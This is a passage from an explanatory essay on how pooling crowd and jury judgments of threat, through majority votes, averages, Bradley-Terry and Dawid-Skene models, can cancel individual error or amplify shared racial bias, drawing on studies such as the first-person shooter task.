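| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | attack | phone |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | attack | wallet |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | attack | keys |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | no attack | gloves |

The men in recordings 3 to 6 belong to a group that Ana, Ben and Cal associate with violence. Cal also pressed the wrong key for recording 2 and was briefly unsure about recording 6. Dee and Eli watch the hands and are right every time.

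A majority vote corrects Cal's slip because nobody else made it, but it keeps the mistake about the phone, the wallet and the keys because three of the five raters shared it. The final labels are right for three of the six recordings.

The mean keeps more information. An engineer who stored the means and labeled a recording an attack only if its mean was at least 0.7 would get all six recordings right. But she can't know that 0.7 is the right cutoff, and with another set of recordings it might cause her to miss a knife that only three raters noticed.

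### Turning comparisons into scores

Paired comparisons produce a list of winners, but an engineer usually wants a number for each item. The Bradley-Terry model, also called Bradley-Terry-Luce, gives each item a positive strength. The chance that raters choose item *i* over item *j* is *i*'s strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A fitting procedure then searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

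Suppose the five raters compare recordings and say which looks more threatening. Four choose the phone over the tissue, and three choose the knife over the phone. If the tissue has a strength of 1, the phone needs a strength of 4, since 4/(4+1) is four in five. The knife needs 6, since 6/(6+4) is three in five. The model then predicts that raters would choose the knife over the tissue about 86% of the time, although nobody compared those two recordings.

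TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to rank game players, processes comparisons one at a time. It keeps an estimated score and a measure of uncertainty for each item. Each win raises an item's score and each loss lowers it, with bigger changes when the result is surprising or the item has had few comparisons. Dubey and colleagues say TrueSkill needs 24 to 36 comparisons per picture to produce stable rankings. They had fewer than eight safety comparisons per picture, so instead of using scores, they trained a neural network directly on pairs of pictures to predict which one a volunteer would click.

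Comparisons have an advantage over ratings because they remove the effect of a rater's general nervousness. A nervous rater may give every picture a high danger score, but in a comparison she still has to choose the more dangerous of two pictures. Comparisons don't remove a preference that most raters share, and converting choices to scores can make that preference more visible.

Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020), in *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, found this in a personality dataset of ten thousand short clips of people talking to a camera. For each pair of clips, one rater chose which speaker seemed, for instance, more outgoing, or whom they would rather invite to an interview. The dataset's builders converted these choices to scores with a Bradley-Terry model, and researchers used only the scores until Jacques Junior and colleagues went back to the original choices.

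They took pairs of speakers from different groups and checked how often each group came out ahead, first in the raters' choices and then in the scores:

| Pairs and question | Raters' choices | Converted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men, more outgoing | 55.3% to 44.7% | 61.6% to 36.7% |
| White against black speakers, interview | 53.0% to 47.0% | 56.8% to 41.4% |
| White against black women, interview | 54.4% to 45.6% | 60.5% to 37.7% |

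The scores don't add up to 100% because some speakers tied. In the last row, the gap grew from about 9 percentage points to 23, but it didn't grow in every comparison. When Asian men were compared with African-American women on openness to experience, a 13-point gap in the choices nearly disappeared in the scores, though that result is based on only 428 pairs.

The usual pattern probably arises because single choices are much noisier than scores. Suppose every woman in the set seemed very slightly more outgoing than every man, so that raters chose the woman 55% of the time. Given enough comparisons, the model would score every woman above every man, and the woman would rank higher in 100% of mixed pairs. Converting choices to scores would have removed the idiosyncratic error and kept the shared preference. If this explanation is right, the raters' bias need not have grown, but an employer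 who ranked applicants by score would still act on the larger gap.

These raters judged personality, in one project several years ago, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for threat. But the same arithmetic applies whenever someone turns clicks about the safety of streets into a ranking.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Majority voting gives Cal's slips the same weight as Dee's careful answers. Giving reliable raters more weight would be an improvement, but it requires knowing who is reliable. In the late 1970s, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's reliability from the votes alone.

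Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, explain the method and its many descendants. It treats the true label as hidden and gives each rater a table of error rates: how often she says "attack" when there is one, and how often when there isn't. A simpler version, the one-coin model, gives each rater a single accuracy. The procedure alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the accuracies. Software works with probabilities throughout, but firm labels are enough to follow it on the six recordings:

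1. Take the majority labels as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater with that guess. Ana, Ben and Cal each match it five times out of six, Dee and Eli three times.
3. Turn each accuracy *p* into a weight, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). Ana, Ben and Cal get 1.61. Dee and Eli get 0, because three out of six is no better than tossing a coin.
4. Count the votes again with these weights. For recording 6, Ana and Ben add up to 3.22 for "attack". Cal's 1.61 is the only weight on the other side, so the label changes to "attack".
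5. Compare the raters with the new labels. Ana and Ben now match all six, Cal four, and Dee and Eli two.

At this point the labels stop changing. Dee and Eli's weights have become negative, so the procedure counts a "no attack" answer from either of them as evidence *for* an attack. It rates them worse than chance, although they were right about every recording. It also mislabels the gloves, which a plain majority got right.

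The full model uses separate error rates, so it has to estimate more from the same six rows and may not overturn the label on recording 6. But if it starts from the majority labels, it first estimates that Dee and Eli miss three out of four attacks.

The arithmetic is correct, but the one-coin model fits the votes equally well if Dee and Eli are right six times and the other three are right twice each. A rater who is wrong four times out of six is as predictable as one who is right four times out of six, so we cannot tell from the votes which account is true. The procedure reaches the first account because it starts from the majority.

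Even unlimited votes would leave a related ambiguity in the model, because the votes would look the same if someone swapped the label names and reversed every rater's error rates. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers resolve this with an extra assumption, such as that each rater is right more often than wrong. If most raters share a stereotype, that assumption is false for the recordings that the stereotype leads them to misjudge.

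The method also assumes that raters make their errors independently once the true label is fixed. Ana, Ben and Cal don't, because they all go wrong when a man from the feared group reaches for something harmless. The model doesn't account for a shared cause of error, so their agreement makes them look skilled. Some newer methods find clusters of raters who answer alike and count each cluster more like a single rater. Here, one cluster would say "attack" and the other "no attack", and the engineers would still need to find out what the man was reaching for to know which was right. A few recordings with known outcomes would help far more, because Dee and Eli's record on those would raise their weight on the rest.

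The weighting works well when raters' mistakes are mostly independent. Ibrahim and colleagues compare the methods on three datasets with known answers. On one, with 39 raters and 108 items, majority voting got 21% of the labels wrong and Dawid-Skene 12%. On the other two, error fell from 35% to 30% and from 10% to 7%. Researchers needed the known answers to measure this improvement. Developers usually pool threat judgments because they have no such answers, so they can't check this way whether Dawid-Skene reduces their own errors.

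### Whose answers the majority drops

Dee and Eli are invented, but real datasets also contain raters whose judgments the majority label represents poorly. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, looked for them in three collections of text that people had labelled for hate speech, emotion or sentiment. They measured each rater's agreement with the majority labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

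Some labels, such as joy, represented nearly all raters about equally, but others did not. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, more than 450 of the 1,481 raters did. Some of these raters may have been careless or misunderstood the task, and a majority vote should remove such errors.

The sentiment data also included the raters' race, gender and politics, so Prabhakaran and colleagues could check whether majority voting discarded some groups' answers more than others'. White raters' agreement with the majority averaged a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for black raters, a statistically significant difference. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did conservatives, moderates and liberals.

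The racial difference is small, about a fifth of the standard deviation among raters of the same race (roughly 0.26), so a rater's race is a poor predictor of how often the majority overruled him. The raters were also judging whether a text was positive or negative, which is quite different from judging danger. Still, the study shows that a developer who stores only the majority label cannot check for such a difference.

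Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore distinguish four amounts of information that a dataset can contain:

- one pooled label for each item;
- the share of raters who gave each answer;
- every rater's answers, without names or backgrounds;
- every rater's answers, with information about the rater.

They recommend publishing individual answers and, where safe, the raters' backgrounds. Jigsaw's Civil Comments release reached the third level. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* (2022) studied how raters' identities affect their labels, using a new sample of 25,500 comments from the archive.

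### Labelling in 2025 and 2026

Majority voting is still widely used despite these criticisms. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) call it the most common and simplest way to combine labels. However, a bound they derive suggests that in small crowds it may accumulate a bias that raters share instead of filtering it out. One of their test cases uses Jigsaw toxicity votes collected years earlier.

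Developers' use of crowd judgments has changed more. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama used large amounts of crowdsourced labels to adjust how their models respond. Raters can now be other models as well as people, and the mathematics of pooling their votes is the same for both.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried substituting AI for human raters of street safety. Using the Place Pulse method, 50 volunteers compared 1,000 pictures of Chengdu, China, each with about 40 others. A picture gained a point when a volunteer thought it looked safer than the other, lost a point when it looked more dangerous, and scored zero when the volunteer could not decide. The researchers then had multimodal language models make the same comparisons and measured how closely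 the results matched the volunteers' scores, which they treated as the ground truth.

Before voting, the volunteers read guidelines that listed busy commercial areas and clean pavements as safe, and damaged buildings, piled-up rubbish and remote roads as dangerous. Guidelines like these make answers more consistent, which is useful if the guidelines are right. They also make agreement weaker evidence, because if 50 people read that rubbish is a sign of danger and then say that a street with rubbish looks dangerous, their agreement partly reflects the instructions. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite research showing that perceived safety and actual crime rates do not match well.

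### The jury and the label compared

Trials and labelling projects both rely on agreement when the answer cannot be measured directly. Nobody can measure whether a fear was reasonable, and the engineers cannot see what was in the jacket. If most of the jurors or raters share a stereotype, nothing in either process corrects it.

The two procedures differ in almost everything else:

| | Jury in a self-defence trial | Threat label |
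|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Usually twelve people, whom the court can question and dismiss | Crowd workers, or volunteers who found a website |
| What they see | Evidence and argument from both sides | One comment, clip or picture |
| Discussion | Jurors argue until they agree or give up | Raters answer alone |
| Doubt | Favours the defendant | An even split can count as a threat |
| Reasons | Jurors give them to one another | Nobody asks for them |
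| Review | A convicted defendant can appeal | The person in the picture rarely knows the label exists |
| Reach | One defendant | Every system that someone trains on the data |

Discussion probably matters most. In a jury room, Dee could tell the others to watch the hand in recording 3 again, and her reason might persuade three of them to change their votes. In the labelling pipeline she can only vote, and if the engineers use Dawid-Skene, each correct vote against the majority lowers her weight. But discussion also lets a confident juror talk the others into a mistake, whereas raters who never meet cannot copy one another's errors.

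Labelling projects also choose raters differently from the way courts choose jurors. A lawyer can question potential jurors about their attitudes and object to them, though they may not answer honestly or know their own biases. The Place Pulse team did not ask volunteers their age. A labelling project could easily improve on jury selection, since it can recruit thousands of people and measure how each group answers, if someone is willing to pay for it.

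Jurors keep their reasons private, which limits the jury's advantage over raters on reasons. But a court leaves a record of the evidence and the instructions, which other judges can examine. The *Goetz* appeal depended on how a prosecutor had explained two words to a grand jury. Rating guidelines are the nearest equivalent to these instructions. Researchers can criticise them in print, but no one has to relabel the data in response.

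A bad label on a photograph does far less harm to any one person than a bad verdict, which can send someone to prison, but the label affects more people. In *Are Safer Looking Neighborhoods More Lively*, De Nadai, Dragicevic and colleagues (2016) studied Milan and Rome. Place Pulse volunteers had made about 25,000 safety judgments of 3,897 pictures of the two cities. To fill in the map, the researchers used a neural network, trained on scores from volunteers' clicks, to rate another 158,018 pictures that no volunteer had judged.

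## When combining judgments cancels error and when it enlarges shared bias

Three raters who shared a stereotype outvoted Dee and Eli on half of the six recordings. An engineer could hire a hundred more raters, but whether that helps depends on what kind of errors they make and whether she averages their answers or counts their votes.

### Averages

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton collected the entries in a competition to guess the weight of an ox. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, report that the average entry was closer to the true weight than the winning entry was. Some people guessed too high and others too low, each for different reasons, so most of their errors cancelled out.

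To see what would have happened if they had also shared a mistake, suppose the company sorts its jacket recordings into batches of twenty and asks raters how many men in each batch took out a weapon. The company knows the answers, so it can score the guesses. Three numbers describe the raters' errors:

- **Shared bias, *b*.** This is how far the typical rater is off, averaged over many batches. If raters usually guess one weapon too many, *b* is 1.
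- **Individual spread, *s*.** This is how far a single rater's error typically strays from *b*, measured as a standard deviation.
- **Error correlation, *r*.** This is how strongly two raters stray in the same direction on the same batch. It is 0 if one rater's straying tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if they always stray together.

Bias and correlation are easy to confuse because both involve people making the same mistake. Bias is present in every batch, whereas correlation comes from conditions that change between batches but affect many raters at once, such as poor light that makes everyone guess high on Tuesday's recordings.

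If the company averages the guesses of *n* raters, the expected squared error of the average is:

*b*² + *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

The formula follows from splitting each rater's error into *b* and a deviation that averages to zero over many batches. The error of the group's average is then *b* plus the average deviation. Squaring this gives *b*², the square of the average deviation, and a cross term that averages to zero. The square of the average deviation is the sum of all *n*² products of one rater's deviation with another's or with itself, divided by *n*². The *n* products of a rater's deviation with itself average *s*², and the *n*(*n* − 1) products of two different raters' deviations average *rs*². Adding these up and dividing by *n*² gives the second part of the formula.

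If raters have a bias of one weapon and a spread of two, one rater's expected squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging a hundred independent raters reduces the spread's contribution from 4 to 4/100, so the total is 1.04. Averaging removes 99% of the error from the spread but none of the error from the bias, so the average guess of even a million raters would still be about one weapon too high.

A small correlation makes the crowd much less useful:

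| Raters | Squared error, *r* = 0 | Squared error, *r* = 0.1 | Effective votes, *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.44 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.004 | 1.40 | 9.9 |

The last column gives the number of independent raters who would have done as well. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of raters has the same correlation, as here, setting *s*²/*m* equal to the second part of the formula and solving for *m* gives the effective number of votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

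The number of effective votes never reaches 1/*r*, which is 10 when the correlation is 0.1, however many raters the company hires. Going from a hundred raters to a thousand adds less than one effective vote. The company would do better to look for raters whose errors are less alike, because halving the correlation would double the ceiling to 20. But more effective votes would still reduce only the second part of the formula and leave *b* unchanged.

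A company that knows the outcomes can easily correct for *b* by subtracting it from every average. Without outcomes, it cannot estimate *b* from the guesses, and *r* is almost as hard to estimate. If raters all give a high number to the same batch, they may have been fooled by the same thing, or the batch may contain a lot of weapons.

### When everyone sees the same recording

Judges who look at the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never speak to one another. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) worked out how this affects a jury.

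In Dietrich and List's model, the truth about the defendant produces a body of evidence, and the jurors see only that evidence. Dietrich and List imagine an ideal reader who draws the best possible conclusion from it. The evidence is misleading if even this reader would reach the wrong verdict, as might happen if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. They assume that each juror agrees with the ideal reader more than half the time, whatever the evidence, and that jurors interpret the evidence independently.

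As the jury grows, its majority becomes practically certain to agree with the ideal reader. The majority's chance of being correct therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit.

Suppose the evidence misleads in one case out of ten, and each juror reads it as the ideal reader would 70% of the time. Each juror is then right 66% of the time. If 101 such jurors made their errors independently, the majority would be right in more than 99.9% of cases. Because they all rely on the same evidence, the majority is right in only about 90%.

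The jacket recording stops before anyone can tell the phone from a knife, so a million raters could not identify the object any better than one careful rater could.

Dietrich and List point out that the model's ideal reader is a partly normative idea, because this reader needs an initial estimate of how likely guilt is and a threshold for reasonable doubt. This matters for threat judgments because raters of street recordings face the same choice of threshold when they weigh false alarms against missed attacks.

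The other is the assumption that jurors interpret any evidence better than chance, which is optimistic. If most of them treat a man's skin colour as a sign that he is armed, they will often misread recordings of black men. A larger jury will then converge on the misreading, and can do so even when the recording would not have misled an ideal reader.

### Condorcet's theorem and its reversal

Averages suit guesses about weight or the number of weapons. Most threat labels, and all verdicts, are a choice between two answers, and the best-known result about those comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem has two assumptions:

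1. Each voter has the same chance *p* of being right, and *p* is more than one half.
2. Whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.

It follows that, with an odd number of voters, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the number grows. If each of 101 voters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time can easily give more tails than heads in five tosses, but will hardly ever do so in a thousand.

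The theorem has empirical support. Bang and Frith cite studies of skin and breast cancer diagnosis in which the majority judgment of several independent doctors was more accurate than that of the best single doctor.

But when *p* is below one half, the same arithmetic makes the majority less accurate than a single voter. If each of 101 voters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further.

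The reversal is hard to notice because a crowd that is wrong becomes more consistent as it grows. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, studied the consistency of experts, including doctors who read scans for breast cancer. When the decisions of five of these doctors were pooled, the number of real cancers caught varied 52% less. The reduction was 54% for skin cancer and 41% for the equivalent measure in fingerprint analysis. This is good for patients, because their diagnosis depends less on which doctor they see. But Kurvers and colleagues add that when individuals are right less than half the time, pooling reduces both disagreement and accuracy.

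Two people who are each right 45% of the time, independently, disagree on about half of all recordings. Two panels of 101 such people, each deciding by majority vote, disagree on about 26%. Two panels of 1,001 disagree on well under 1%, though both are nearly always wrong. An engineer who checked her labels by hiring a second large panel would find almost perfect agreement and might well report it as evidence of quality.

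### How a 15-point gap becomes an 82-point gap

A stereotype can put the same raters above Condorcet's threshold of 50% accuracy when they judge one group and below it when they judge another. Suppose they watch recordings of men harmlessly reaching into their jackets for their phones. 40% of raters call the gesture a threat when the man seems to belong to group A, and 55% do when he seems to belong to group B. The gap between the groups is therefore 15 percentage points among individual raters.

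If a majority of 101 independent raters decides each label, a threat label requires 51 votes. For a man in group A, about 40 raters typically see a threat, give or take five, and the panel reaches 51 only about 2% of the time. For a man in group B, about 56 raters typically see a threat, again give or take five, and the panel reaches 51 about 84% of the time. The gap is now about 82 points, although no rater has become more prejudiced.

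If the individual rates are 20% and 35% instead, the gap is again 15 points, but the outcome is very different:

| Raters per label | A and B at 40% and 55%: majority labels | Gap | A and B at 20% and 35%: majority labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% and 55% | 15 | 20% and 35% | 15 |
| 5 | 32% and 59% | 28 | 6% and 24% | 18 |
| 11 | 25% and 63% | 39 | 1% and 15% | 14 |
| 101 | 2% and 84% | 82 | 0% and 0.1% | 0.1 |

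Storing averages would keep the gap at 15 points in both cases, with less random variation around it, because averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias. Majority voting removes the bias when the rates for both groups are below 50%, but keeps it in the result once a group's rate is above 50%.

With five raters, majority voting slightly widens the gap between the groups even when both rates are well below half. Small panels are noisy, so a group that attracts more votes will more often reach three out of five by chance. Many developers pay for three or five raters per item, and they can't count on a majority vote to remove a prejudice that only a minority of raters hold.

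A majority vote removes minority judgments whether they come from prejudice or from recognising a real threat. If the gesture were a real attack that only 35% of raters recognised, a majority vote of 101 raters would miss it about 999 times in a thousand.

If most raters wrongly see a threat in both groups, the gap between the groups is a poor measure of the harm done by pooling. Suppose 60% of raters see a threat in the harmless gesture when someone from group A makes it, and 75% when someone from group B does. A majority vote of 101 raters would then label it a threat 98% of the time for group A and nearly 100% for group B. The gap shrinks from 15 points to about 2, so by that measure the labels are fairer, but only because almost everyone in both groups is now wrongly labelled a threat.

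These figures also assume that the recordings within a group are all equally alarming. Real ones vary, and this can change the result. Suppose that in each group half the men reach slowly and half reach fast. For group A, 10% of raters see a threat in the slow gesture and 70% in the fast one, an average of 40%. For group B the figures are 25% and 85%, an average of 55%. Majorities will call nearly every fast gesture a threat and nearly every slow one harmless, for both groups. The 15-point gap in individual judgments disappears from the majority verdicts because the stereotype raises the percentages for group B without moving either one across 50%.

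Less extreme variation between recordings has a milder effect. The beta-binomial model, a standard way to let the share of alarmed raters vary smoothly between recordings, makes votes on the same recording correlated. If this correlation is 0.1 within each group, 101 votes carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and the gap grows from 15 points to roughly 35 instead of 82. Large amplification requires many recordings on which the crowd is almost evenly divided and a stereotype decides the majority. Ambiguous gestures are the most likely to divide the crowd this way, and they are also the ones for which people most want a second opinion.

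The example shows a problem with how people usually apply Condorcet's theorem. The raters are right about group A 60% of the time and about group B 45% of the time, so if the recordings are split evenly between the groups, they are right 52.5% of the time overall. A huge panel of such raters would be right about nearly everyone in group A and wrong about nearly everyone in group B, so it would be right about half the time. But an engineer who knew only the 52.5% figure would think Condorcet's first condition held and expect the panel to be right almost always.

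The second condition failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that voters who never influence one another can still have correlated errors, because they share causes such as the same witnesses, the same concepts or the heat in the room. Here the common cause is the man's apparent group. We can restore independence by looking at each group separately, but then we find a group about which most raters are wrong. The encyclopedia describes this as a general tension, since independence is plausible only if we hold fixed everything that sways the voters together, and we will then almost inevitably find circumstances in which the typical voter is wrong more often than right. It therefore rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible as untenable, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

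### Are groups more biased than their members?

Jurors talk before they decide, so counting independent votes is at best a rough description of what they do. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, asked whether groups that reach a decision together are more or less biased than individuals. They divided biases according to how a researcher would demonstrate them:

- A **sin of commission** is using information that a norm tells the judge to ignore, such as a victim's race.
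- A **sin of omission** is ignoring information that the judge ought to use.
- A **sin of imprecision** is missing an answer that a theory specifies exactly.

Judging a gesture by the man's apparent group is a sin of commission if the relevant norm forbids it. A researcher can measure this bias by varying only the forbidden information and seeing how much the verdicts change. It is much easier to demonstrate than a sin of imprecision because the researcher doesn't need to know the right verdict.

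Kerr and colleagues found fewer than thirty studies that compared bias in individuals and groups. The studies covered fifteen biases, seven of which had been studied only once. Groups were more biased than individuals somewhat more often than the reverse, but there was no clear pattern overall or within any of the three kinds of bias. Results were also mixed in studies of jurors swayed by things other than the evidence, though discussion increased the bias more often than it reduced it.

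To explain the mixture, Kerr and colleagues used a social decision scheme, a model the psychologist James Davis introduced in 1973. It is a table that lists every way a group's members could divide at the start and the chance that each division ends in each verdict. The members' individual leanings determine how often each starting division occurs, and combining those frequencies with the table gives the chance of each verdict.

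Under a proportionality scheme, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the members. Under simple majority, the larger side always wins. Under equiprobability, every verdict with at least one supporter is equally likely, as might happen if members care more about harmony than about the answer. No researcher seems to have found a real group that follows strict proportionality, but proportionality is a useful baseline because it reproduces the individuals' bias exactly. Some majority scheme fits many real groups, including juries.

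Now suppose some forbidden fact, such as lurid publicity before the trial, makes individual jurors 10 points more likely to convict. Kerr and colleagues point out that the effect on the jury depends on how strong the rest of the case is. In an evenly balanced case, the fact might raise the rate from 45% to 55%. In a weak case, it might raise it from 5% to 15%. For a group of eleven, the three schemes give these results:

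| Scheme | 10-point bias in a balanced case becomes | 10-point bias in a weak case becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | 10 points | 10 points |
| Simple majority | 27 points | 0.3 points |
| Equiprobability | 0.1 points | 20 points |

So two researchers could study the same prejudice in the same kind of jury and reach opposite conclusions only because one wrote a stronger case for the prosecution. The majority row shows the same effect that turned 15 points into 82. Kerr and colleagues also find it in the 1992 US presidential election, where Bill Clinton's 6-point lead over George H. W. Bush among voters became a 37-point lead in the electoral college.

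Kerr and colleagues use this arithmetic to reinterpret an experiment that seemed to show that deliberation removes jurors' bias. Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller reported in 1978 that mock jurors held a lawyer's obnoxious manner against that lawyer's side, and that the effect vanished after they deliberated. Kaplan thought that discussion had focused the jurors on the evidence. Kerr's group replies that the cases were so lopsided that adopting the majority's view could have produced the same result without improving anyone's thinking. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, so a smaller bias after discussion is weak evidence that discussion corrected anyone.

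A bias can also prevail in a group when only a minority holds it. On some questions, group members share an idea of what counts as a good argument, and one or two people who make that argument can persuade the rest. This usually helps with an arithmetic problem, because the persuasive answer is the right one. But Kerr and colleagues stress that what persuades a group need not match the standard a researcher uses to judge the group's answer. They cite an experiment by Scott Tindale and colleagues on the conjunction error, the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. When three of a group's four members had avoided the error on their own, the group still made it 58% of the time.

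In their legal example, English common law forbids a juror to treat a defendant's religion as evidence of guilt, but a court in Nazi Germany might have accepted that argument as obviously correct. If jurors in a self-defence trial all assume that a man's race indicates how dangerous he is, a single juror who mentions his race could change the verdict, even if the others had not been thinking about it.

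Raters who merely see one another's answers can have a similar problem. In *Population-level amplification of perceptual bias*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues used payments to give participants a weak bias towards seeing what would profit them. Participants who saw others' answers perceived more accurately than those who worked alone, but also showed significantly more of the induced bias. A project manager who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

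### What a larger crowd does to the group gap

Singer and colleagues studied the same problem with general theorems instead of examples. One result suggests that majority voting accumulates bias as the crowd grows. Another shows that the gap between groups in the majority's labels approaches the gap in the true labels. The two results rely on different assumptions, so they do not contradict each other.

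They measure unfairness by the group gap, which they can calculate without knowing the true labels. But a gap isn't necessarily a bias. Singer and colleagues construct a rater who treats the two groups identically in every situation. If we adapt their example to street recordings, the rater calls 80% of night-time scenes and 20% of daytime scenes threatening, whoever is in them. Suppose three quarters of one group's recordings are from the night, but only a quarter of the other's are. He then labels 65% of the first group's recordings threatening and 35% of the second's. The 30-point gap comes from where and when the cameras were recording.

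Their result about accumulation is an upper bound on the majority's gap. To calculate it:

1. Add up the group gaps of all the individual raters.
2. For each group, find the standard deviation of the number of "threat" votes, and take the smaller of the two.
3. Divide the sum by this standard deviation and multiply by about 0.47.

In the proof, making one rater slightly readier to say "threat" changes the outcome only when the other raters are evenly divided, and the chance of that is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of raters. If all the raters have a similar gap, these small effects add up, and their total can grow with the square root of the number of raters. Quadrupling the number of raters therefore doubles the bound, until it passes 100 points and no longer rules anything out.

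With rates of 40% and 55%, the bound is close to the real gap for small crowds. The bound is 32 points with five raters, when the real gap is 28, and 48 points with eleven, when the real gap is 39. With 49 or more raters, it exceeds 100 points. With rates of 20% and 35%, the bound grows in the same way, but the real gap shrinks almost to zero as the crowd grows.

Singer and colleagues' conclusion that small crowds accumulate bias does not follow from the bound alone, because an upper bound only limits how large the gap can be. The bound also does not depend on the direction of each rater's bias. If half the raters were prejudiced against group A and the other half equally against group B, their prejudices would largely cancel in the vote, but the bound would be just as high as if they were all prejudiced against the same group. Bias does accumulate in some cases, such as the one with 40%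 and 55%, but identifying those cases requires calculating the actual gap.

The reassuring theorem applies to very large crowds. Singer and colleagues call a rater competent if their chance of being right exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin, for both groups and in every situation. If enough of the crowd is competent, the gap between the groups in the majority's labels approaches the gap in the true labels, and the difference between these two gaps shrinks exponentially with the number of raters. The share of competent raters required depends on their accuracy. If the other raters might be wrong every time, and the competent ones are right at least 60% of the time, more than 83% of the crowd must be competent. If the competent ones are right at least 90% of the time, 56% is enough.

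Both results assume that raters vote independently once we fix the man's group and the other relevant features of the recording. They differ in whether raters are competent about each group, meaning right more than half the time. When 20% of raters see a threat in the harmless gesture from group A and 35% see one from group B, raters are right 80% of the time about group A and 65% about group B. As the number of raters grows, the majority's gap falls to zero, which is the true gap because no one in either group was attacking. When the rates are 40% and 55%, raters are right only 45% of the time about group B, so the theorem doesn't apply and the gap approaches 100 points.

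The theorem also relies on the one-coin model, in which a rater is as good at recognising attacks as at recognising harmless gestures. A stereotype violates this assumption. Someone who is too ready to see a threat from group B will wrongly accuse more of its harmless members but also catch more of its real attackers, so a single accuracy figure for group B cannot describe him.

This affects how to read the simulations Singer and colleagues ran to illustrate the theorems. They drew each artificial rater's accuracy at random, between 50% and 100% for one group and between 60% and 100% for the other, and made half of each group's true labels positive. As the number of raters grew towards forty, the gap between the groups in the majority's labels approached the true gap, as the theorem predicts. With fewer than about fifteen raters, they report, majority voting amplified the bias.

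But if the simulated votes follow the one-coin model, these raters have no stereotype to amplify. When half the true labels are positive and errors are equally likely in both directions, a rater calls half of each group positive, however accurate he is. The majority vote of any odd number of such raters does the same. The extra gap in small crowds might come from chance differences between the simulated samples, or from ties in even-numbered crowds, which the voting rule counts as positive. The simulation illustrates convergence reasonably well, but it doesn't test what happens when raters share a prejudice.

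In another simulation, most raters were wrong more often than right, and the majority's gap did not converge. In a third, accuracies ranged only from 49% to 51%, and the gap did converge, because raters who are nearly guessing at random treat both groups alike. Their labels would pass a fairness audit based on the group gap but would be useless for finding attacks.

Even when pooled judgments converge, the gap between groups approaches the gap in the true labels, which may not be zero. Singer and colleagues consider that the true labels might themselves be unfair, and offer an algorithm that narrows the gap after pooling. An engineer still needs to know whether her raters are right more than half the time about each group. As with Dee and Eli, a few recordings with known outcomes would help her more than extra votes, provided she scores them separately by group and by what the man was holding.

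## How much of the error in human threat judgments is shared

The raters of the jacket recordings are invented, and the amount of bias they share was chosen to suit the examples. To find out how much bias real people share, a researcher would need to have many people judge the same items, establish the truth about each item, and measure how much error remained after pooling the answers. Hardly anyone has done all of this for threat. In laboratory games, researchers know the truth because they set it themselves, but nobody is in danger. Judgments of real streets and faces are more natural, but the truth about them is harder to establish.

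### Decisions to shoot

In February 1999, four plain-clothes police officers in the Bronx ordered Amadou Diallo not to move as he stood in the doorway of his building. Diallo, who was unarmed, reached into his pocket, and they fired 41 shots and killed him. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) asked whether the officers would have waited a moment longer for a white man. Nobody can answer that for Diallo, so they studied the general question with a video game that psychologists now call the first-person shooter task.

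In the game, a man suddenly appears in a scene such as a park or station, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. The player has a fraction of a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". The player loses 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one.

With 850 milliseconds to respond, 40 students made few mistakes. They shot armed black men about 10 milliseconds faster than armed white men, and took about 11 milliseconds longer to clear unarmed black men than unarmed white men. When Correll and colleagues cut the time to 630 milliseconds for another group, the bias moved from speed into errors:

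| Mistake, per 20 trials | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to shoot an armed man | 2.46 | 1.48 |
| Shooting an unarmed man | 2.40 | 3.29 |

If these players had shot unarmed black men only as often as unarmed white men, they would have made 27% fewer of those mistakes. They could tell guns from other objects equally well for both races, but their threshold, meaning how threatening a man had to look before they shot him, was lower for black men.

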